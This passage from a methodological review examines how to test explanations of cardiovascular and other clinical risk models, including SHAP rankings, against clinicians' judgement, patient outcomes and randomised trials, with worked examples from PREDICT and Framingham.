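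A study of insulin doses raised agreement with clinicians without changing the model. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked three endocrinologists to pick the three most influential factors for each recommended dose. The ten factors ranked highest by the explanation method included 58.6% of these picks. When the researchers changed the method to penalise attributions that contradicted medical knowledge, the figure rose to 80.6%.

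The endocrinologists didn't know which version they were judging, which is a strength. But the dosing model didn't change, so the higher figure doesn't mean that its reasoning became more clinical. The explanation method fits a regression to the model's outputs, and penalties of this kind usually worsen the fit, so the new explanations may be more plausible but less faithful to the model.

Different explanations can also match the same experts' judgement. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) compared three explanation methods on medical records. In one dataset, SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition agreed with each other less than any other pair of methods, but the explanations from each included at least three of the predictors that experts had suggested.

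### What doctors say and what they do

Clinicians' own rankings can be inaccurate too. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues gave 35 English family doctors descriptions of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol, each containing 13 facts. The doctors marked how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers used regression to calculate how much each fact had influenced each doctor, then asked the doctors how much they thought it had. The table shows how many doctors said a fact made them more likely to prescribe, and for how many the regression gave that fact a statistically significant weight in that direction.

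| Fact about the patient | Said so (of 34) | Decisions showed it (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Smoking | 11 | 3 |

With only 130 cases per doctor, the regression could have missed small influences, so the right-hand column is probably too low. Even so, the gap for family history is very wide. The doctors also disagreed with one another about whom to treat, with a Kendall's W of only 0.25.

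Smoking shows why the wording of the question matters. Nineteen doctors said they were less likely to prescribe a cholesterol drug to smokers, and eleven actually were. Some thought smoking was so dangerous that treating cholesterol would be a waste of effort, and others withheld the drug to encourage patients to quit. A ranking based on these prescriptions would make smoking look protective, although the doctors knew it causes heart disease.

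Other studies have inferred how much weight doctors give each factor from their decisions in the same way. *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* (Hancock, Mason and Murphy, 2012) studied eight hospital doctors using 45 descriptions of possible heart failure, and *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* (2000) studied 38 Swedish family doctors. The method could also provide a reference ranking for a risk model's explanations.

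### Experiments with false explanations

Researchers can only find out whether clinicians recognise false explanations by showing them some. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image-recognition models, all supposedly 97% accurate. Each explanation highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of an image and came with a score showing whether it was faithful to the model. The researchers had taught the participants what the score meant. Participants rated the models from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

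The doctors rated models that distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Highlighting the relevant area instead of an irrelevant one raised their average rating by 1.81 points when the explanation was faithful and 1.11 when it wasn't. Faithfulness raised the rating by 0.82 points when the area was relevant and 0.11 when it was irrelevant, but neither increase passed the study's strict significance test. The doctors therefore rated a model about one point higher when an unfaithful explanation highlighted the relevant area than when a faithful explanation highlighted an irrelevant one.

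The doctors were right to be wary of a model that used an irrelevant part of the X-ray, but wrong to trust a model because of an explanation whose score indicated it was unfaithful. Students whom the researchers had taught to tell male from female butterflies made the same mistake with butterfly pictures, so knowledge of the subject seems to be the cause, not medical training. The study was small and its explanations were invented. In practice, though, doctors rarely get a faithfulness score.

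Agreement may affect trust much less when the explanations are real. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) measured how much dermatologists' reasons overlapped with an AI system's when both reached the same diagnosis. Across 871 images, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087.

He and colleagues tested false explanations of insulin doses on eight doctors. In ten cases, they shuffled the factors and their contributions without telling the doctors. The benefit of having an explanation, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank or became a harm, especially for junior doctors. Because the researchers made sure that the false explanations contradicted medical knowledge, the experiment doesn't show whether doctors would notice a false explanation that looked right.

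*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used subtler decoys, although its participants weren't clinicians. Participants judged the size of a prediction model's errors with no written explanation, with the right one, or with one written for a different prediction. Their accuracy was 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% respectively, and these differences could be due to chance. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also tested non-clinicians, who were about equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations but solved puzzles better with the useful ones.

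The largest experiment on clinicians tested whether explanations could warn them about a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in nine written cases. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations made the bias visible, for instance by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80.

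This result seems to conflict with that of Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, who found that doctors rated a model lower when it used the wrong part of an image. The difference may be due to the tasks, since those doctors were deciding whether to recommend a model, while the clinicians in the larger experiment were diagnosing a patient and could see the model's answer.

### Why experts approve of false explanations

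A clinician who sees a ranking before giving their own only has to decide whether it's reasonable, and most rankings of established risk factors can be defended. They could justify putting cholesterol first by citing the statin trials, smoking by citing its hazard ratio, or diabetes by citing the Brazilian guideline.

Authors can find support in clinical guidelines even for a factor that isn't in their data. *Explainable Transfer Learning with Residual Attention BiLSTM* (2025) reports a SHAP ranking for heart disease in which thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, comes second, and describes this as consistent with European and American cardiology guidelines. But the column is called "thal" and one of its categories is "fixed defect", a result of a heart scan that uses thallium, so it almost certainly records the scan rather than the blood disorder.

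The expected factors are also few. With seven inputs, as on the Framingham chart, a random ranking puts age and blood pressure in the top two places, in either order, one time in 21. Most readers would accept a looser match. If they expect at least two of age, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes in the top three, a random ranking will meet that expectation 63% of the time.

Language models can also give plausible but unfaithful reasons for their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the medical concepts that language models cited had driven their answers. Only 19% of the cited symptoms had, and 32% of the anatomical terms, the highest share of any category. A clinician who read these reasons would have seen relevant medical terms attached to correct answers.

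### Designing a fair comparison

Suppose researchers want to compare a SHAP ranking of seven risk factors with cardiologists' judgement. Different measures of importance rank the factors differently, so the researchers first need to specify one and ask a precise question about it. For a global SHAP ranking, they could describe a population and ask which factor accounts for most of the difference in risk between patients. If they asked only "Which risk factor is most important?", each cardiologist would have to choose a measure.

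The cardiologists should answer alone, before they see any prediction or explanation. Doctors can be wrong about how much weight they give each risk factor, so the researchers could also ask the cardiologists to estimate the risk of a few dozen imaginary patients and calculate the weights from those estimates, as Evans and colleagues did for prescribing.

The next step is to measure how well the cardiologists agree with one another. If they hardly agree, there is no shared clinical ranking for the explanation to match, and averaging their answers would hide this. If they do agree, the researchers can compare each cardiologist's ranking with the average of the others' rankings. No one could reasonably expect an explanation to come closer to that average than a typical cardiologist does.

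The researchers should choose the statistic and the threshold before they collect data. With seven factors, a Spearman correlation of 0.71 or more would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With four factors, only a perfect match is that unlikely. But beating chance is a low standard, because a list copied from a textbook would probably beat it too.

Including false explanations makes the test harder. After giving their own rankings, the cardiologists would rate genuine and false explanations without knowing which were which. Some of the false explanations could come from a model that the researchers train after randomly reassigning the outcomes among the patients, so that any pattern it learns is accidental. If cardiologists rate these as highly as the genuine explanations, they aren't responding to the content.

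Many scrambled rankings will look odd, however, and cardiologists can reject them just by knowing what is plausible. The researchers therefore also need decoys that list the factors in the expected order, whatever the model does. If the cardiologists approve of these decoys as often as the genuine explanations, their approval is no evidence that the explanations reflect how the model works. The cardiologists could also try to pick the genuine explanation from pairs. With 20 pairs, someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

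*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) argues that false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline and that empty ones are better. That makes sense for measuring whether an explanation helps people, but a study of whether experts can recognise false explanations has to include them. It should use past cases, so that no patient's treatment depends on a false explanation, and the researchers should tell the participants afterwards which explanations were false.

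Researchers should investigate each large disagreement instead of reporting only an average. The cardiologists may have had a different population in mind, or the model may have divided the importance of blood pressure between two related inputs. A column may be mislabelled, or the model may have learned a pattern that will not hold in another hospital.

### Reviewing explanations to find errors

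Expert review is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of inputs. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. Hospital staff can see why, and can also spot a weakness that a good accuracy score would not have revealed: the predictions could fail if the hospital changed how it arranged such visits.

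An objection like this is useful because it gives researchers something to check in the data or the model. A clinician's approval does not, because the model may be sound, the explanation may have left out the strange input, or the clinician may have found a way to justify that input.

Clinicians can find a strange input only if the explanation includes it. One penalty that He and colleagues added was meant to stop explanations from emphasising missing records. If their dosing model does respond to missing records, the endocrinologists needed to know, and the penalty made it harder to find out. Clinical rules can safely limit the changes recommended in a counterfactual, but an attribution meant for checking a model should show what the model uses, even if it looks odd.

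The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues also suggests that clinicians shouldn't have to do this checking while they are diagnosing a patient. Hospitals could make it a separate task, done before they introduce a model and at intervals afterwards. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends comparing the factors that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to wrong ones. For a heart attack model, reviewers could make this comparison between patients it correctly classed as low risk and patients it classed as low risk who later had a heart attack.

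## Checking explanations against patient outcomes

To find out whether a risk factor predicts heart attacks and strokes, researchers need to know which patients later had one. But a mismatch between an explanation and these outcomes doesn't show whether the model or the explanation is wrong. If an explanation ranks cholesterol as the second most important factor but cholesterol predicts hardly any events, the model may have learned something false, or the explanation may have misdescribed a good model.

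An explanation can also agree with patient outcomes and still misdescribe the model. The unfaithful explanation of the hypothetical hospital model ranked age first and systolic blood pressure second. It would probably pass a test against outcomes, even though the model used neither variable.

Researchers can first check whether an explanation faithfully describes the model's behavior, for instance by changing one input at a time and comparing the model's response with the explanation. If the explanation passes, a mismatch with patient outcomes suggests that the model is wrong, not the explanation.

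Anyone checking an explanation against patient outcomes has to decide what it means. "Smoking adds to your risk" can mean that knowing who smokes helps to predict cardiovascular events, or that quitting would prevent some of them. A cohort study can test whether smoking helps to predict events, but testing whether quitting prevents them requires an experiment or something close to one.

### Does the factor help to predict events?

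The test requires patients whose records were not used in training, preferably from other hospitals or later years. Researchers first check the model's discrimination, usually with the C-index, and its calibration. If the model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have an event.

Poor calibration can make attributions the wrong size. A calibration slope of 0.8 means patients' real risks differ, on the log scale, by only 0.8 times as much as the model predicts. Attributions on that scale are about a quarter too large overall, although their order may still be right. Calibration within groups is a more specific test. If a model's predictions are correct for non-smokers, but it predicts an average risk of 20% for smokers when only 14% of them have an event, the model gives smoking too much weight.

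Researchers commonly measure how much a factor contributes with a removal test or a permutation test. In a removal test, they train the model again without the factor and see how much worse it predicts events in the test patients. This measures the information that the other factors can't replace. In a permutation test, they keep the original model but shuffle the factor's values, so that each patient gets someone else's blood pressure, for example. They then see how much worse the predictions get, which measures how much this particular model relies on the factor.

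In Yan and colleagues' study of falls, SHAP values from a random forest suggested that 22 of the 58 factors contributed almost nothing. To check this, the researchers refitted a Cox model without those 22 on about 196,000 patients and tested it on about 49,000 others. The C-index fell by 0.001, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.002, so the model with the remaining 36 factors ranked patients by risk almost as well as the model with all 58.

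This result provides little evidence about the order of those 36 factors. The researchers also didn't try dropping a different set of 22, which might have made just as little difference if many of the factors overlap. One of the factors they dropped was visual impairment, an obvious cause of falls. The researchers suggest it was too rare or too weak a predictor to register.

To test a whole ranking, researchers would remove each factor in turn, rank the factors by how much the model's predictions worsen, and compare that order with the explanation's. They should test each factor alongside the others, because its strength can change a great deal when the model includes them. In the American cohorts that Pencina and colleagues analysed, adding the other factors lowers the hazard ratio for systolic pressure from 1.57 to 1.33 and raises the ratio for smoking from 1.52 to about 2. Smoking was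 less common among older participants, so a model without age understates its effect.

### When removal and permutation disagree

Factors that carry the same information can get very different results in the two tests. Suppose a model predicts artery wall thickness from systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and cholesterol, all measured in standard deviations. It gives each pressure a weight of 0.5 and cholesterol a weight of 0.4. The two pressures have a correlation of 0.7, cholesterol is unrelated to either, and the model is correct apart from random noise.

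Permuting a factor with weight w raises the average squared error by 2w². Removing the factor raises it by w²(1 − r²), where r is the factor's correlation with the overlapping factor.

| Increase in squared error | Systolic pressure | Diastolic pressure | Cholesterol | Both pressures together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.70 |
| Removal and refitting | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

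Cholesterol ranks as the least important feature by permutation and the most important by removal. The rankings differ because researchers refit the model after removing a feature, but not after permuting one. When they remove systolic pressure, the refitted model's weight on diastolic pressure rises from 0.5 to 0.85, which recovers about half of the performance the model would otherwise lose.

If the measurements are roughly bell-shaped, interventional SHAP gives average absolute values of 0.40 for each pressure and 0.32 for cholesterol, so it ranks them in the same order as permutation does. A researcher who tested this ranking by removal would find that the two disagree, even though the model is right and SHAP describes it correctly.

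Treating systolic and diastolic pressure as one factor solves the problem in this example, because blood pressure then ranks well ahead of cholesterol in both tests. The researcher has to shuffle the two readings as a pair, which also avoids creating patients whose diastolic pressure is higher than their systolic. Another option is to shuffle systolic pressure only among people with similar diastolic pressure, but that raises the error by 0.26, which puts systolic pressure below cholesterol, as in the removal test. A study therefore has to state which test it used and how it grouped related factors.

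The ranks also need confidence intervals. Researchers can recalculate both the losses and the explanation's ranking on a thousand resamples of the test patients and report the range that contains 95% of each factor's ranks. If smoking ranges from second to sixth by its effect on prediction, any explanation that ranks it within that range is compatible with the data. To include the uncertainty from training, researchers would also have to retrain the model on a new sample of training patients each time.

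### PREDICT, one statement at a time

A Cox model is simple enough for researchers to check every part of its explanation. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) set out to do this for PREDICT, a Cox model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate five-year cardiovascular risk. Its developers fitted it to data from 401,752 patients, who had 15,386 cardiovascular events. It has 12 predictors and 3 interactions, in which the effect of one predictor depends on another: age with diabetes, age with systolic pressure, and systolic pressure with use of blood pressure tablets.

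The framework divides an explanation into statements small enough to test, each describing what a part of the model does, with evidence for it. For example, one statement is that each extra year of age raises risk by 7–8%. The evidence is the age coefficient, 0.0756 for women and 0.0676 for men, so each year multiplies the event rate by e^0.0756 = 1.078 for women and e^0.0676 = 1.070 for men.

Twelve statements describe the predictors, and five more describe how they combine, because a reader who knows the separate effects of age and blood pressure also needs to know whether to add or multiply them. Merry and colleagues call a model inherently explainable if such statements can describe all its parts and all their combinations in terms the intended readers understand. They doubt that most regressions with 10,000 inputs would meet this definition, because hardly anyone could form a usable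 picture of the whole model from a list of 10,000 effects.

Some of the statements about PREDICT are wrong, as anyone with the coefficients can check. One is that ex-smokers have 15–25% extra risk, but the hazard ratios printed below it are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men. Another is that diabetes roughly doubles risk at age 40 and multiplies it by about 1.4 at 70. According to the paper's coefficients, diabetes multiplies risk by about 2.5 for women and 2.2 for men at 40, and by only 1.3 and 1.2 at 70.

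Merry and colleagues produced the first draft with an AI tool and report that they then checked every claim by hand, but the paper still has a blank placeholder for the number of hours this took. The errors show that the explanation needed more checking. They also illustrate a strength of the framework, because a reader can find a wrong number in a precise statement but has much less to check in a bar chart of SHAP values.

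All this evidence concerns the model. Merry and colleagues acknowledge this, writing, "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong." They also attribute ex-smokers' extra risk to damage that has only partly healed, and the higher risk of people on blood pressure tablets to doctors prescribing the tablets to people already at risk. Both explanations are plausible, but no calculation on the model's coefficients could confirm them.

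The paper also repeats results from patients, in whom PREDICT has a C-index of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 0.98, while age alone has a C-index of 0.69. Without age, the model's R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes it explains, drops from 0.30 to 0.08. This strongly supports ranking age first, although the paper doesn't mention whether anyone refitted the model after removing age. It gives no such figures for the other 11 predictors.

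Other researchers could extend the framework by linking each statement to evidence about patients. The table shows what that would involve for three statements.

| Statement about PREDICT | Evidence about the model | Evidence about prediction | Evidence about change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of age raises risk by 7–8% | Coefficient for age | Event rates by age in new patients | None possible |
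| Each extra 10 mm Hg of systolic pressure raises risk by 15–18% | Coefficient for systolic pressure | Event rates by pressure in new patients | Trials of blood pressure treatment |
| People on blood pressure tablets have a 34–40% higher risk | Coefficient for tablets | Event rates in treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike | The same trials, in which treatment lowers risk |

The statement about tablets could pass the first two checks and still be badly wrong as advice.

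### Does changing the factor change the risk?

Randomised trials provide the best evidence about the effect of changing a risk factor, because assigning treatment by chance makes the groups similar at the start. The hazard ratios in Pencina and colleagues' risk model imply much smaller benefits than the trial results they used. A ratio of 1.33 for a 28 mm Hg difference in blood pressure corresponds to a 10% lower coronary risk for each 10 mm Hg, compared with 21% in the trials. A ratio of 1.18 for 40 mg/dL of non-HDL cholesterol corresponds to a risk about 15% lower for each 38.7 mg/dL, compared with 25% in trials that lowered LDL cholesterol by that amount. Someone who read the blood pressure ratio as a treatment effect would underestimate the benefit of treatment by about half. Possible reasons for the gap are that a single blood pressure reading is a noisy measure of a person's usual pressure,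 that some participants began treatment during the study, and that the drugs may also work in ways that a blood pressure reading doesn't capture.

Pencina and colleagues avoided the problem by taking only each person's starting risk from the model. They calculated how far the person's systolic pressure was above 130, used the trial results to work out the proportional reduction in risk, and applied it to the starting risk. A counterfactual explanation could combine a model and trial results in the same way.

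PREDICT can serve as a test case, applied to a 62-year-old man of European descent with an untreated systolic pressure of 150. He has never smoked, has no diabetes, atrial fibrillation or family history of early heart disease, takes no other heart medicines, and is average for cholesterol and neighbourhood deprivation. The table uses the coefficients that Merry and colleagues list to show how his predicted five-year risk changes if his pressure falls to 130.

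| Calculation | Five-year risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PREDICT, 150 without tablets | 6.3% | – |
| PREDICT, 130 without tablets | 5.0% | −1.3 points |
| PREDICT, 130 with tablets | 6.6% | +0.3 points |
| Trial effect applied to the 6.3% | 4.0% | −2.4 points |

The trial-based figure comes from applying the 21% reduction twice, once for each 10 mm Hg, which leaves 0.79 × 0.79 = 62% of his starting risk. This calculation relies on the effect on coronary disease also holding for strokes, heart failure and peripheral artery disease, which PREDICT also counts.

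If only the pressure reading changes, PREDICT's estimate of his risk falls by a little over half the trial-based reduction. If his doctor correctly records that he now takes tablets, his predicted risk rises. His treated pressure would have to fall below about 123 for his predicted risk to be lower than it was at 150 without treatment. For the same reason, stopping his tablets lowered a man's predicted risk in the Framingham counterfactual.

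The 6.6% may still be a good prediction for 62-year-old men who take tablets and have a blood pressure of 130, since many of them will have had years of higher pressure, but it is a poor estimate of the effect treatment has had on this man.

The gap is similar for cholesterol. Suppose his total cholesterol is 220 mg/dL and his HDL is 50 mg/dL, which gives a ratio of 4.4, the average for men in PREDICT. Lowering his LDL by 38.7 mg/dL without changing his HDL brings the ratio to about 3.6. PREDICT then lowers his predicted event rate by about 10%, or 14% if the doctor also records that he takes a lipid-lowering drug, compared with the trial figure of 25%.

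Genetic studies can help where trials are missing or short. Some people inherit variants that give them slightly higher LDL cholesterol throughout life. Chance largely determines which variants a child inherits, so comparing carriers with non-carriers resembles a trial that began at conception. The method can mislead if a variant also affects the heart in ways other than through LDL cholesterol. It also measures the effect of a lifelong difference, which may be much larger than the effect of taking tablets for five years.

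Low HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease well, and a patient whose HDL rises from under 35 mg/dL to 60 or more scores 4 points lower on the Framingham chart. But drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks in trials, and genetic variants that raise only HDL seem to offer little protection. An explanation that attributes a large share of a patient's predicted risk to HDL can therefore be faithful to the model and supported by outcomes, even though there is little evidence that patients would benefit from a counterfactual explanation's suggestion to raise HDL.

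Researchers can't test the effect of age or sex in a trial because they can't assign either to patients. A study that checks explanations against trials should therefore list the factors it could and could not test.

### Reporting and appraisal guidelines

The main guidelines for prediction models cover much of what these tests need, but not the explanations. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report, none of which concerns explanations. Authors can follow the checklist fully without stating which version of SHAP they used, what the background data were, or how they decided that a ranking agreed with clinical knowledge. Yan and colleagues, for example, followed TRIPOD+AI, but it does not cover the threshold they used to decide which SHAP values were negligible.

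Collins and colleagues ask authors to justify the sample size, report discrimination and calibration, describe how the test patients differ from the training patients, and provide the full model so that others can run it. These items are useful for testing an explanation. For example, outsiders can't run a permutation test without access to the model.

The guideline's longer companion, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), adds that authors who use synthetic data should explain why and how they created them. Authors who balance the numbers of patients with and without an event should describe how they corrected the inflated risk estimates this produces. Authors should also report any checks on whether the choice of predictors and the predictions for individuals are stable, but the checklist doesn't mention the stability of an explanation's ranking of predictors.

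Collins and colleagues point out that their checklist is for reporting and not for judging quality. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that readers can use to judge quality. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. One is whether the predictors would be available when doctors use the model, and another is whether information leaked from the training data into the test data. Such a leak may have inflated the results of the stroke model that Dubey and colleagues explained.

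None of the 34 questions is about explanations. Moons and colleagues define bias as systematic error in the estimate of how well a model predicts. A study can therefore receive the best rating, a low risk of bias, even if its explanation is entirely false, so the rating does not support a SHAP chart shown next to it.

### Practical limits

Outcome tests need many events, especially to separate factors as close in importance as blood pressure and smoking, whose C-index gains in the American cohorts differ by only 0.001. In the test by Yan and colleagues, with about 49,000 patients, the confidence interval for the change in C-index was 0.002 wide. This is only a rough guide, because the width depends on the outcome and the factors removed, but it suggests that even a very large cohort might not show which of two similar factors matters more. Halving the width requires about four times as many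 events. The study of new diabetes patients by Jiang and colleagues had 584 people in total.

Testing a what-if prediction within a single trial is just as demanding. Researchers could enter participants' values before and after treatment into a risk model and compare the predicted reduction in risk with the difference between the treated and untreated groups. For men of average age, PREDICT's coefficients imply a 15% lower event rate for each 10 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure, compared with 21% in the trials. Distinguishing these figures in a trial of a 10 mm Hg reduction would require roughly 3,000 events. If 6% of participants had an event, the trial would need about 50,000 people, so researchers usually have to rely on results pooled from many trials.

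Treatment that begins during follow-up can make an important risk factor look weak, and more effective treatment makes it look weaker. Suppose people with high blood pressure have a risk of 20% without treatment and everyone else has a risk of 10%. Doctors then treat half of the people with high blood pressure and lower their systolic pressure by 20 mm Hg, which cuts their risk to about 12%. The average risk in the high-pressure group falls to 16%, so the ratio of its risk to everyone else's falls from 2 to 1.6. A model trained on these patients would give blood pressure less weight than if no one had been treated, and a removal test would also show it as less important.

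Under the expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist, researchers should report treatments that patients received between the prediction and the outcome. This helps readers judge how much treatment may have affected the outcomes, but it doesn't correct the estimates. Excluding patients who began treatment would create a new bias, because doctors tend to treat the people at highest risk. Researchers can instead model how doctors chose whom to treat and estimate what would have happened without treatment, but the result depends on having a record of the reasons for those choices.

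Results may also fail to transfer to another population. Removing smoking from a model barely worsens its predictions where few people smoke, as among the Korean women in the study by Lee and colleagues. A SHAP ranking from a population with many smokers would differ from the result of the outcome test there, for reasons unrelated to the ranking's quality. Researchers can prevent this by recalculating the explanation on the test patients before comparing the two.

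Some models can't be tested in another country without changes. PREDICT includes New Zealand's own index of neighbourhood deprivation and separate coefficients for Māori and Pacific patients. Anyone testing it in Europe would have to replace or drop these inputs, and would then be testing a different model. Trial results also have to apply to the patients being studied. Pencina and colleagues applied the same proportional reductions at every age, so the large benefits they calculate for people over 75 depend on the trial results holding at that age.
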